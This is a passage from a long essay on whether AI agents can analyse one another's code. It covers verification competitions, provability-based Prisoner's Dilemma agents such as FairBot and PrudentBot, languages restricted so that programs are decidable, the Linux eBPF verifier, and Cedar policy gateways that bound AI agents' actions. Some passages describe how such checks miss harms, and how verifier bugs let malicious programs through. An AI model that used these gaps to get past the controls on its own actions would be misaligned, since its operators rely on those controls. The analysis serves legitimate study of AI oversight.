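The scoring also encourages caution. A correct proof earns 2 points and a wrong proof loses 32. Finding a real violation earns 1 point and a false alarm loses 16. Giving no verdict scores 0, so a tool should answer only if it is more than 16/17, or about 94%, likely to be right. A tool built for a different purpose can score very badly. Meta developed Infer to point programmers to likely bugs, and according to SV-COMP (2026), it scored −104,028 in a category where all 6,789 programs satisfied the property. That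 score requires at least 6,502 false alarms. A programmer can dismiss a false alarm after looking at the code, but an AI agent that trusted these verdicts when deciding whether to cooperate would have defected against nearly every program.

PROTON did surprisingly well on a version of the halting problem. It won the competition's category for deciding whether a program always terminates, solving 1,780 of 2,146 tasks and giving one wrong answer. It left only 203 tasks, or 9.5%, without a usable verdict, against 27% for the runner-up, UAutomizer. But every task in the competition comes with an expected answer, so the category includes only programs for which someone already knew or had worked out whether they terminate.

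The annual Termination Competition is less restrictive, and its organisers often don't know the right answers themselves. The Termination Portal's *Termination Competition* traces it to a 2003 workshop where teams tried their programs on problems that people wrote on a blackboard. A tool can answer "yes", "no" or "maybe". *termCOMP ’26* (Frohn, 2026) reports only one new proof in the category for C programs, but 131 by a single tool in a category for string rewriting, where a program repeatedly replaces pieces of text according to fixed rules.

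Jörg Endrullis, a contributor to this competition, also submitted 14 problems in a related category. He had designed them to run forever without falling into a repeating loop, which is the pattern that tools look for. The tools found loops in three of them and solved none of the other 11. Frohn also lists a faulty termination proof by AProVE, one of the strongest tools, and a disagreement between two other tools that nobody could resolve. In some categories a separate program checks the proofs, and a cautious reader would want such a check too.

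Results also depend heavily on the kind of program. In SV-COMP's published scores, CPAchecker got 4,709 out of 4,709 for finding memory errors in the Juliet programs, small programs written to test analysers. The best score was 3,456 out of 4,440 on rules for Linux device drivers, and 14 out of 100 on overflows in BusyBox, a widely used collection of command-line utilities. The best score on a module that Intel wrote to isolate virtual machines was 71 out of 1,014, and most tools scored zero or less. These low scores may be due more to the competition than to the module, because Beyer and Strejček had recently expanded this category from 146 tasks to 836 and introduced a new function that they were still encouraging tools to support.

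### What a reader could learn from this

A reader should expect "unknown" often and have a sensible action ready for it. UAutomizer proved 11,686 of the 24,567 correct programs, or 48%, and wrongly certified 3 of the 11,835 incorrect ones. Suppose a reader recognises cooperators as well as UAutomizer recognises correct programs, and that, as before, a share p of opponents do whatever the reader does and the rest always defect. A reader that cooperates only with opponents it has certified earns about 0.95p on average, because it gets 2 from nearly half of the willing cooperators and almost nothing from anyone else. Cooperating with everyone without reading any code earns 3p − 1 on average.

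If 40% of opponents are willing to cooperate, the careful reader earns 0.38 and the indiscriminate one earns 0.20. Once the share passes 49%, cooperating with everyone earns more, and at 80% it earns 1.40 against the careful reader's 0.76. A reader could do slightly better still by cooperating on "unknown" and defecting only against proven defectors. UAutomizer found the violation in 41% of the incorrect programs, and at that rate this reader would earn about 1.48 when 80% of opponents are willing to cooperate. However, anyone who learned of that policy could write a defector that the reader can't analyse. Defecting on "unknown" earns much less in a mostly cooperative population, but it is the only one of these policies that still works when the population might change in response. In a real negotiation, the reader would usually have milder options than defecting, such as declining the deal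 or agreeing to a smaller one.

The reader should also ask narrow questions. SLAM checks a driver against one rule at a time, such as a rule about locks, and can ignore any code that doesn't affect that rule. Likewise, a reader that wants to trade only needs to know whether its opponent will cooperate on this input, not whether the opponent is trustworthy in general or which decision theory it uses. If only 50 of the opponent's 10,000 lines of code can run on that input, the reader can ignore the rest.

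Finally, analysis succeeds most often when the program's author wants it to. Airbus's engineers write in a restricted style because they have to convince regulators. Driver developers wanted Microsoft's approval. The seL4 team designed their kernel and its proof together, and avoided features of C that would have made the proof harder, such as calls through function pointers. BusyBox's developers, by contrast, presumably had no verifier in mind. An agent that reads another agent's code may therefore get better results than the competition's averages if the other agent gains from being understood, as a cooperator usually does.

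### Where the comparison breaks down

An engineer whose tool raises a false alarm can change the program. For the five-line opponent, the simplest fix is to delete y and test x in line 5, which leaves its behaviour the same but lets interval analysis prove that it cooperates. Much of program analysis's success in industry depends on such changes, because a team can go back and forth between tool and code until the alarms stop. An agent that reads its opponent's code can't edit it. At most, the agent can refuse to deal with opponents it can't analyse, which may give their authors a reason to rewrite them.

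The Astrée team also adapted the tool to the program, which was worth months of work because Airbus would use the same family of programs for decades. An agent analyzing an opponent it meets only once can't tailor its analysis this way, although it could prepare in advance for a type of opponent it expects to meet often.

Engineers also usually know what they want to prove. The proof that the seL4 kernel is correct depends on a specification of about 4,900 lines. In a program game, the specification is one line, "returns C when given my code". Outside the game, writing a specification may be much harder than it was for seL4. An agent that hires another to negotiate a contract wants it to bargain honestly and not leak confidential information, but nobody has a formal definition of either. The hiring agent could still prove some useful things, such as that the other agent's program never opens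 a network connection except to an approved address. This would limit leaks, but the program could still bargain dishonestly.

The competition's programs also differ from real AI agents. They are ordinary C and Java programs, whereas many agents use a neural network to make decisions, and analyzing one requires different methods. With exceptions like Endrullis's problems, nobody wrote the competition's programs to defeat the analysis tools.

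Program games differ from driver checking in another way, even if both sides are friendly. A device driver behaves the same way whichever tool Microsoft uses to check it, but an opponent in a program game may run its own analyser on the reader and act on the result. To predict that opponent by these methods, the reader has to prove something about an analyser, which is a large program full of searches and loops. If two copies of UAutomizer tried to predict each other, each would have to determine what result the other would return about it within the time limit. With 15 minutes each, both would almost certainly return "unknown", and if both defected on that result, they would get 0 each.

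## The view that agents can be written so that their behaviour is decidable

Two copies of UAutomizer, which wasn't designed to be predictable, can't predict each other. People who want their agents to deal with each other could instead write both in a restricted language that makes their behaviour decidable. Rice's theorem applies to languages in which any program can be written, and players can agree to use a smaller one. Whether a text follows the smaller language's grammar is decidable, so an agent can check its opponent's text and refuse to deal if it doesn't conform.

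### Finite-state strategies

The smallest useful languages describe machines with a fixed number of states. These machines suit a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, the machine plays the action attached to its current state, then changes state according to what its opponent did. A two-state machine can cooperate until its opponent first defects, then defect in every later round.

If the reader has m states and the opponent has n, there are only mn pairs of states. After at most mn rounds some pair must recur, and play repeats forever from there, so a reader that simulates mn rounds knows every future move. It can also decide whether the opponent would ever defect against anyone by checking whether any sequence of moves leads to a state in which the opponent defects.

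These machines can't express much. *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) gives the example of a player who answers every defection with two. If the opponent defects n times and then cooperates, this player has to remember to defect 2n times, and no fixed number of states is enough for every n. In the one-shot program game, a finite-state machine that reads code character by character can't even implement CliqueBot, because its own text is always too long for it to recognise. Recognising a text of 1,000 characters takes more than 1,000 states, and listing those states takes more than 1,000 characters.

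### Languages in which every program halts

In a *total* language, every program halts on every input. One way to design such a language is to ban recursion and replace "while" with "repeat n times", where the program sets n before the loop starts. Programmers can still take any program that always finishes within a billion steps and rewrite it as a loop that repeats a billion times and does nothing once the work is done.

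Even in a total language, it is undecidable whether an opponent ever cooperates with anybody. This is because the opponent described earlier runs a program M for a limited number of steps, which needs only "repeat".

Even decidable questions can be hopelessly expensive. This program halts:

```
n = 1
repeat 5 times:
    repeat n times:
        n = 2 * n
```

Each pass of the outer loop multiplies n by 2^n, so n grows from 1 to 2, 8, 2,048 and then 2^2059. The fifth pass therefore has to perform 2^2059 doublings, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar point about chess, which is finite but has around 10^44 positions. An opponent that cooperates if White can force a win, and defects otherwise, would be short and certain to halt, but nobody knows which action it would take.

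A total language doesn't exclude ContraryBot either. Suppose an analyser written in the language correctly predicted every opponent written in it. ContraryBot only has to run that analyser on itself and do the opposite. This requires no loops beyond the analyser's own, so ContraryBot belongs to the language too, and the analyser is wrong about it. A perfect predictor for the language therefore has to be written in a larger one, which means a referee could use it but the players couldn't. For the players to predict each other, the language must also restrict how their programs can depend on each other.

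### Strategies that refer to each other's actions

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge represent a strategy as a decision tree in which every branch has a condition. A condition can refer to any player's past, present or future moves, so a player can write "cooperate if and only if the other player cooperates". They evaluate these conditions by model checking, which tests whether a finite system satisfies a formula about its behaviour over time. An outcome is *coherent* if the conditions justify every action in it.

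If both players submit that strategy, mutual cooperation is coherent, but so is mutual defection. The texts don't have to match, since "cooperate unless the other player fails to cooperate" also works. If one player instead cooperates exactly when the other defects, no outcome is coherent. Van der Hoek and colleagues regard having several coherent outcomes as natural, because ordinary games can also have several equilibria. They identify a condition that guarantees exactly one coherent outcome, and prove that checking whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *From Model Checking to Equilibrium Checking* develops a related method for checking what will be true of a system if its agents choose strategies that are in equilibrium.

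Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that the approach isn't an algorithm when there are several coherent outcomes or none. A program has to choose one action, so it needs a rule for these cases. The paper replaces the condition "if the other player cooperates" with "if I can prove that the other player cooperates".

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

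Their FairBot cooperates if and only if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with it. PA is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and it can also express statements about programs. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. DUPOC is FairBot with a proof budget.

When FairBot plays itself, both copies cooperate. This is less obvious, because each copy needs a proof that the other will cooperate and, as Critch describes, neither seems able to make the first move. They cooperate because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. The notation □A means "PA proves A". *Löb's theorem* is that if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A. The statement □A → A just means that A is true if PA proves it, but PA can prove this statement only when it can also prove A itself.

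Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □B → A and □A → B. If PA proved "A and B", it would prove each separately, and both FairBots would cooperate. So PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B), and by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B", which means both searches succeed. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev, and add that the two FairBots can use different programming languages and, within limits, even different axioms.

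FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, and so earns 2 where it could have earned 3. PrudentBot avoids this with a second test. In the notation of provability logic, the two agents are:

```
FairBot(X) = C     if and only if   □[X(FairBot) = C]

PrudentBot(X) = C  if and only if   □[X(PrudentBot) = C]
                               and  □[¬□⊥ → X(DefectBot) = D]
```

Here X is the opponent and ⊥ is a contradiction, so ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. PrudentBot's second test requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot if PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails this test.

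Both are *modal agents*. A modal agent's action depends only on what PA can prove about how its opponent acts, either toward the agent itself or toward a fixed list of simpler modal agents. The list is necessary because, as Barasz and colleagues prove, a modal agent without one must cooperate with CooperateBot if PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot.

### Working out the outcome by hand

One can calculate the actions of two modal agents without finding any proofs, by using a series of *worlds* numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each world, every statement about an agent's action is either true or false, and □A is true if A is true at every lower-numbered world. World 0 has no worlds below it, so every statement that begins with □ is true there. As the numbers rise, each agent's action eventually stops changing, and the agent takes that final action.

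World 0 represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent and proves everything, which PA can't rule out by itself. The statement □⊥ is true only at that world, because ⊥ is false everywhere.

When FairBot plays FairBot, both cooperate at world 0. At world 1, each looks at world 0, where the other cooperated, and so cooperates again. The same happens at every later world, so they settle on C.

When FairBot plays DefectBot, DefectBot defects at every world. FairBot cooperates at world 0 because it has no lower world to check. From world 1 onward, FairBot defects because DefectBot defected at world 0.

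**PrudentBot against CooperateBot.** CooperateBot always cooperates, so PrudentBot's first test succeeds at every world. The second test concerns the statement "if PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot". This statement is true at world 0, because "PA is consistent" is false there, and false from world 1 on. The test therefore succeeds at worlds 0 and 1 and fails from world 2 on.

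| Agent and opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Final action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | D |

The method also shows why PrudentBot's second test includes the condition "if PA is consistent". Against DefectBot, PrudentBot cooperates at world 0 and defects afterwards, just as FairBot does. The condition excludes world 0 from the test, so PrudentBot passes its own test and cooperates with itself. Without the condition, PrudentBot's cooperation at world 0 would make the test fail from world 1 onwards, and two PrudentBots would defect against each other.

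A modal agent can be written to be contrary without causing a contradiction. Suppose an agent cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent defects, and it plays FairBot. Both cooperate at world 0. At world 1 the contrary agent defects, because FairBot cooperated at world 0, while FairBot still cooperates. From world 2 on, both defect. The contrary agent is meant to cooperate with defectors, but it defects against FairBot because PA can't prove that FairBot will defect.

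The calculation always ends, and quickly. Once a statement □A becomes false it stays false, because the world at which A failed is below every later world. The agents' actions depend only on statements of this kind, so if none of these statements changes from one world to the next, nothing will change after that. If the match-ups involve B such statements in total, the actions settle by world B. The running time is therefore polynomial in the length of the agents' definitions, including those of any simpler agents they mention. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a workshop version of the same work by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, describes a Haskell program that calculates outcomes efficiently.

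### Unlimited proof search

These results assume that each agent can find any proof that exists, however long. As *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* points out, whether a statement has a proof is undecidable, so FairBot as defined above isn't strictly a computer program. An observer can calculate in polynomial time what FairBot would do, but FairBot couldn't calculate this by searching for proofs.

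Barasz and colleagues regard this as a simplification. They expect that versions with a proof budget can be built, and that all of their theorems will still hold if the budgets are suitable. Critch proved such a result for FairBot, but Critch and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing logic is adequate for bounded versions of all modal agents. The bounded version of PrudentBot remains an open problem.

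Players could avoid undecidability by submitting formulas instead of programs. A referee would evaluate the formulas world by world and carry out the final actions, so nobody would need to search for proofs. FairBot would still be safe, since it settles on C only if its opponent chose C at every world.

This only works if everyone submits a formula. JustBot, another agent from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates with any opponent that provably cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can tell JustBot and FairBot apart, so no modal agent can exploit JustBot. An ordinary program can exploit it by comparing its opponent's text with FairBot's and cooperating only if they match. JustBot then cooperates while the program defects, which gives JustBot −1. Writing an agent in a decidable language therefore doesn't protect it from opponents written outside that language.

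### AI built from parts that halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar restriction for entire AI systems. Developers would start with a finite set of components that they had proved to halt and to behave acceptably, and combine them only in ways that preserve both properties. They could build infinitely many systems this way without further proof. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because nobody has to analyse an arbitrary system.

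Melo and colleagues' main example puts a neural network inside a simple filter. A *judge* function checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. For instance, a bidding agent's judge could reject every bid above £100 and send "no bid" instead. Another agent could verify this limit by reading the judge and the few lines around it, without understanding the network. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is writing a judge that captures what people want.

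The network must also halt, or the judge will never receive an output to check. For agents that run in a loop, Melo and colleagues suggest a step counter that forces the system into one of a small number of final states, perhaps 32, which specialists could examine individually. They want the system to halt within a tractable time and give 2^80 steps as an example, but at a billion steps per second that would take about 38 million years.

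They also suggest giving the agent a utility function in which the penalty for running eventually exceeds any possible reward. This is much weaker than a counter, because it guarantees halting only if the agent maximises that function. That assumes what they set out to verify, namely that a trained system pursues the objective its developers gave it.

Gumbau Mezquita objects to the proposal on two grounds. Checking safety can be intractable even for one fixed system that halts, and we cannot infer from its halting what the system will become after it modifies itself. Melo and colleagues accept the first point, writing that verification becomes possible but "not necessarily tractable". The second matters less if the system is allowed to modify itself only by the approved operations, since these preserve the guarantee of halting.

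However, they claim too much when they write that making halting decidable also makes other properties decidable. The opponent that runs M for a limited number of steps is a counterexample. Their claim does hold if inputs have a fixed maximum length, as in their neural-network example.

### What restricted agents give up

Modal agents can't base their actions on an opponent's text, so CliqueBot isn't one of them. They also can't check whether an opponent is safe from exploitation by any possible agent, because a modal formula can mention only a fixed list of agents. The framework of Barasz and colleagues has no probabilities, which an agent would need to cooperate with an opponent that is 95% likely to reciprocate.

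Modal agents can also miss opportunities to cooperate. WaitFairBot, which has a setting K, defects at worlds 0 to K whatever its opponent does. After that, it cooperates only if its opponent cooperated at every lower world from K on. Up to world K it behaves exactly like DefectBot, so if K is large enough, any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will already have settled on defection. The two never cooperate, though both might have been willing to. Other modal agents punish particular choices. TrollBot cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, and consider PrudentBot good enough for the modal agents one might expect to face.

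A more general objection is that useful AI can't be this simple. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues that any formal system expressive enough for general intelligence will show undecidable and unpredictable behaviour. Even if that is true of the whole system, some of the programs it produces can still have decidable behaviour. For example, a very capable agent can submit PrudentBot's two-line formula.

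But the reader can then learn little from the formula about the agent that wrote it. The reader doesn't need to know more if a referee receives both formulas and carries out the resulting actions, as a payment system might. If the agent acts for itself, the reader needs a guarantee that it will follow the formula, which only an analysis of the whole agent or outside enforcement can provide. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that their setup assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code. The formula also covers only the choice it was written for, so an agent bound to "cooperate" by delivering a report on Friday can still deliver a bad report.

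## Systems in use that refuse code they cannot check

Operating systems, web browsers and cloud services already restrict other people's programs. Some check a program before running it, others check each action as the program runs, and all refuse whatever fails the check. The best-documented case is a part of Linux called eBPF.

### What the eBPF verifier checks

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and a mistake in its code can crash the whole machine. eBPF lets users add small programs to a running Linux kernel, for instance to filter network traffic. Before the kernel runs such a program, a component called the verifier must prove it safe. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists the requirements: the program must end, use only the memory it has permission to use, release every lock it takes, stay within its stack, and never do anything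 undefined, such as dividing by zero.

The verifier is an abstract interpreter. An eBPF program has 11 registers, each holding one 64-bit value. The verifier records whether each register contains a pointer or a number. For numbers, it keeps five descriptions of the possible values. Four are intervals, one for each way of reading the register as a signed or unsigned number of 64 or 32 bits. The fifth marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) explains all five.

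The verifier also follows each path through the program separately. If a register could hold any value from 5 to 15 and the program tests whether it is above 10, the verifier continues with 11 to 15 on one path and 5 to 10 on the other. Every test can double the number of paths. To save work, the verifier stops following a path when it reaches an instruction it has already approved for a set of values that includes the current ones (Linux kernel documentation, *eBPF verifier*). It rejects any program that takes more than a million instructions to explore (Linux kernel documentation, *BPF Design Q&A*). A short program with many tests can exceed this limit.

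The documentation is out of date on loops. One page still describes a first step that rejects all of them, and the Q&A, in wording from an April 2019 kernel patch, describes it as unclear whether the kernel can support them safely. Linux 5.3 began to accept loops later that year. The verifier follows them pass by pass, much as bounded model checking does, until every path has left the loop or it reaches the limit of a million instructions. Later versions added a built-in function, equivalent to "repeat n times" in a total language, that repeats a piece of code up to about 8 million times without the verifier having to follow every pass.

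So the verifier always halts, and it treats "unknown" as "unsafe". The cost of its incompleteness falls on the people who write the programs.

### Safe programs that the verifier rejects

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte u and has at most 800 − u bytes, so it can't go past byte 800. But the verifier keeps a separate interval for each register. It calculates that the second record could start anywhere from byte 0 to byte 800 and be up to 800 bytes long. The record might then end at byte 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program. Interval analysis raised its false alarm about the five-line opponent for the same reason.

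*Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 235 rejections from sources such as Stack Overflow questions and GitHub issues. In 191 of them, the program had a bug. In the other 44 (19%), the source code was correct, and the fix was to change the compiler's output, the environment or the verifier. The sample is mostly problems that people reported, so it doesn't show what share of all safe programs the verifier rejects.

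Jia and colleagues found 72 changes in three popular eBPF projects where developers had rewritten a safe program just to get the verifier to accept it. The most common fix, in 27 cases, was to split or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. The developers of one caching system had to write seven programs when they needed only two.

A false rejection can also do damage. Vishwanathan and colleagues describe an outage in which a machine restarted, the verifier rejected valid programs belonging to Cilium, a widely used networking tool, and a whole cluster of computers lost its connections. They trace such rejections to the verifier analyzing paths that can never run. Suppose a register must equal 15 and the program tests whether it is at most 10. An older version of the verifier checked only the range it had recorded for the register, 0 to 15, and so followed the impossible path.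 On that path the range became 0 to 10, while the verifier's record of the register's bits still gave 15. Because the two records contradicted each other, the verifier assumed the register could hold any value, and it could then reject the program for something that would never happen.

### Unsafe programs that it accepts

The verifier is sound only if its own code is correct. If it calculates that a register is at most 10 when the register can reach 2,000, a program can use that register to write far outside its buffer. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) warns that any logical error in the verifier can let a malicious program through. In March 2020 Manfred Paul won a prize at the Pwn2Own hacking contest by using such an error to take full control of an Ubuntu desktop from an ordinary user's account.

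Researchers have since proved that the verifier's rules for updating its descriptions are sound. However, *SafeBPF* (2024) points out that such proofs cover only parts of the verifier, whose code more than doubled in size in four years. eBPF also has flaws outside the verifier. Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *eBPF Security in the Wild*, classified roughly 2,800 flaws in eBPF and its official tools from 2016 to 2025. The largest group was in the runtime, the part of the kernel that executes programs after the verifier has approved them.

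Linux once let ordinary users load eBPF programs, but Jia and colleagues report that the kernel and the major distributions have moved away from this. They give three reasons: attacks such as Spectre, which exploit the processor and are hard to detect by analysing code; a design that assumes somebody knows what each program is for; and the steady discovery of new bugs in the verifier. The verifier now mainly catches honest mistakes by people who already control the machine. This is discouraging for an agent that reads other agents' code and expects them to be hostile, because eBPF's developers had years of experience and a much simpler language to check than most agents use.

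Even a correct verdict from the verifier covers very little. A firewall that blocks all traffic, or none, can pass. *Heimdall* (2026) describes nine classes of bug that the verifier accepts. In 115 programs, the paper's tool, also called Heimdall, found 137 places where they called a kernel function without checking whether the call had failed.

### Letting the author supply the proof

The eBPF verifier has to find its own proof. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed *proof-carrying code*, which leaves that work to the program's author. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and the author submits a program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel checks that the proof is valid and applies to this program, so it doesn't need to trust the author or verify a signature. If somebody alters the program in transit, either the check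 fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

Linux developers are considering a limited version. Sun (2025) proposed a set of patches, called BCF, that would apply when the verifier can't show that an instruction is safe. The kernel writes a formula for the case where the program reaches that instruction and breaks its safety condition. A solver outside the kernel tries to prove the formula contradictory, and the kernel checks the proof. For the 800-byte buffer, Cai and colleagues give a proof of 33 steps in 852 bytes. Its central step is that u + (800 − u) = 800, which the verifier's intervals couldn't express.

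The kernel's safety still depends on the checker being correct. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker, including steps that it accepted without checking, and they forged proofs that would have let unsafe programs into the kernel. They wrote a replacement and proved that it accepts only valid proofs and runs in time proportional to the size of its input. The replacement guarantees safety only if the verifier writes the right formula.

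Proof-carrying code could help agents that read each other. DUPOC, which defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation, has to search through candidate proofs up to its budget k, and their number grows exponentially with k. If the opponent supplied a proof, DUPOC would only have to check it. Cooperators would have a reason to supply one and defectors couldn't, so a missing proof would be better evidence about an opponent than a result of "unknown" is now. But the opponent would need to see DUPOC's code before writing the proof, because the proof has to show what the opponent does against DUPOC specifically.

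### Checks that barely look at the program

WebAssembly is a compact format for programs that run in web browsers. Before running one, the browser *validates* it in a single pass, checking that every instruction receives values of the right type, that every function the program calls exists, and that every jump leads to the start or end of a block that encloses it. Like CliqueBot's comparison, these checks concern the program's text, so the validator can do them all correctly and quickly. Programmers have almost no extra work to do, because compilers produce valid code automatically.

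Validation does not check the values in a program, so the browser stops any program that tries to access memory outside its own region as it runs. A program can affect the rest of the computer only through functions that the web page has given it. Programs that loop forever or secretly mine cryptocurrency still pass validation.

Smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain, need a stronger guarantee of halting. On Ethereum, the best-known platform for them, thousands of computers repeat every transaction, so one endless loop could stall them all. Ethereum charges for every instruction in units called *gas*. The user who starts a transaction sets a gas limit and pays the fee. If the gas runs out, the network stops the program and undoes its changes, but keeps the fee. Every run therefore ends, though Ethereum doesn't try to determine in advance whether a contract halts. Whether a transaction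 finishes within its limit is decidable.

Gas does not ensure that a contract behaves as its developers intended. In June 2016 an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million, from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a contract. The fund's code sent a user's money before reducing the user's balance, so the attacker's contract could respond to each payment by requesting another against the same balance. Each transaction stayed within its gas limit. Although the fund's code was public, its developers had not foreseen how it would behave when called by a contract written to exploit it.

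### Cedar, a language made for analysis

Amazon Web Services (AWS) restricted a language much further to make its programs' behaviour fully analysable. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, present a language for authorization policies, the rules that determine who may do what in an application. A Cedar policy looks at one request and helps decide whether to allow or deny it. Classmethod, a consultancy, gives an example for an AI agent that handles refunds. In simplified form, it is:

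```
permit (user, action == refund, resource)
when { user.role == "refund-agent" && amount < 200 };
```

Cedar has no loops or recursion, and policy authors can't define their own functions. It also has no regular expressions, which describe patterns in text. A policy can't change anything outside itself or remember earlier requests. Evaluation therefore always ends, and usually takes under a millisecond, according to AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*.

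These omissions also make it possible to answer questions about every request at once. Suppose a developer rewrites the last condition as "the amount is not more than 200" and wants to know whether the new policy allows anything that the old one didn't. An analyser turns both policies into logical formulas and asks a solver for a request that satisfies:

```
role = "refund-agent"  and  not (amount > 200)
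and  not (role = "refund-agent"  and  amount < 200)
```

The solver returns a request from a refund agent for exactly 200. If the developer changes ">" to ">=", no request satisfies the formula, which proves that the new policy allows nothing extra, for any role and any amount. Whether a new policy allows anything extra is undecidable if policies are written in a general-purpose language. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Cedar, describes the analysis of Cedar policies as sound, complete and decidable.

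AWS began using Cedar to control AI agents in December 2025, when it released a preview of a service called Policy, which became generally available in March 2026. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) describes a gateway that intercepts each request from an agent to a tool and checks it against the policies before allowing it. The gateway blocks any request that no policy permits. AWS argues that this can scale only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent. They usually will be, because people can analyze the policies without analyzing the agent, which may be a neural network that nobody understands.

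The operator has to write the policies and loses any useful actions they block. AWS lets operators write rules in English and translates them into Cedar. Automated reasoning then flags policies that are too permissive or too restrictive, but it can't prove that a policy matches what the operator meant.

The refund policy would also let an agent pay out 199 fifty times, for a total of 9,950. InfoQ (2026) explains that Cedar can't express limits on a sequence of actions, such as a cap on the running total. AWS's newer language Dogwood, which builds on Cedar, adds conditions on what happened earlier in a session. One of AWS's examples permits a transfer only to an account that the agent has looked up within the past hour. An agent deceived by a fraudster might still meet this condition by looking up the fraudster's account first.

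### Bounding an agent without predicting it

To *bound* an agent means to establish that its actions will stay within some set, and to *predict* it means to determine which of those actions it will take. The refund gateway bounds an agent by keeping each refund made through it below 200, but that limit isn't enough to predict who will get one.

Bounding an agent's actions avoids the argument that defeats perfect prediction. ContraryBot makes an analyser wrong by running it and doing the opposite of what it predicts. ContraryBot can also run the refund policy and find that the gateway will deny a refund of 500, but if it then requests 500, the gateway still denies it. The policy doesn't predict what the agent will try, so ContraryBot has no prediction to falsify. The judge function that Melo and colleagues proposed works for the same reason.

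In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, however, a bound is of little use. A bound that permits both C and D gives the reader no new information, and one that permits only C turns the opponent into CooperateBot, which few players would agree to submit. Bounds help more when actions vary in size, as payments do. Suppose a share p of opponents do whatever the reader does and the rest defect. Cooperating with everyone then gives a positive average score only if p is above one third. If a wrapper cut the reader's loss from a defection to a tenth of a point, the average would be 2p − 0.1(1 − p), so once p is above about 5%, the reader could deal with opponents it can't predict at all and still gain on average.

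To rely on such a wrapper, the reader needs evidence that it is in place. The AWS gateway controls only the traffic that passes through it, and the agent's own operator writes the policies and can change them. Proving to an outsider which code is running is a separate problem. The wrapper must also detect the harm. A limit on payments is easy to state in Cedar, but no Cedar policy can check whether the agent's description of the goods is true.

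## The view that the limit is computing cost

Ethereum's gas limit and the eBPF verifier's cap of a million instructions each make an undecidable question decidable by limiting how much work a computer will do. On this view, every real agent already has such limits, because its memory is finite and its users will wait only so long for an answer. Some algorithm can therefore answer any question about what one real agent will do to another, and the obstacle is the amount of computation it requires.

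### Finite memory

A machine with n bits of memory and no outside input has only 2^n possible states, so it must either halt within 2^n steps or loop forever. An observer can find out which by running it for 2^n steps.

With 10 bits of memory, this takes 1,024 steps. With 100 bits, enough to store about 12 letters, it takes about 10^30 steps, or 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. In his 1967 textbook *Computation*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, cautioned that arguments based only on a machine's being finite may not carry much significance. His example was a machine with a million parts, each of which can be on or off. The number of its possible states is a 1 followed by about 300,000 zeros. A phone with 8 gigabytes of memory has 64 billion such parts.

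Two agents also can't use the method on each other, because the observer needs about twice as much memory as the machine it observes.

The figure of 2^n steps is the worst case for one crude method. Most programs either halt or start repeating themselves much sooner, so none of this shows that prediction always takes a lot of computation.

### Predicting a program faster than it runs

For some programs, no method of predicting the output is much faster than running them. Suppose a game counts any program that hasn't answered within a million steps as a defector, and some analyser always predicts correctly, within 900,000 steps, whether an opponent will return C in time. ContraryBot can run this analyser on its own code and do the opposite of what it predicts, taking perhaps 901,000 steps. It then meets the deadline and makes the prediction wrong. An analyser that is right about every opponent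 must therefore sometimes use nearly the whole million steps, which leaves an agent with the same deadline almost no time to act on the prediction.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. In its modern form, it compares two time limits, f(n) and g(n), for questions of length n. If g(n) grows faster than f(n) × log f(n), computers can answer some class of questions within g(n) steps but not within f(n) steps. The logarithm accounts for the extra steps one machine needs to simulate another.

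In games with long deadlines, the question "does this program answer in time?" can be very short even though running the program takes very long, because a deadline of a billion billion steps takes only 19 digits to write down. The theorem implies that no method can answer all such questions in a time polynomial in their length. For NP-complete problems, such as checking whether van der Hoek's conditional strategies have a coherent outcome, researchers know of no fast method but haven't proved that none exists.

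This is still a worst-case result, and the program that proves it is ContraryBot again.

### Two agents with a proof budget

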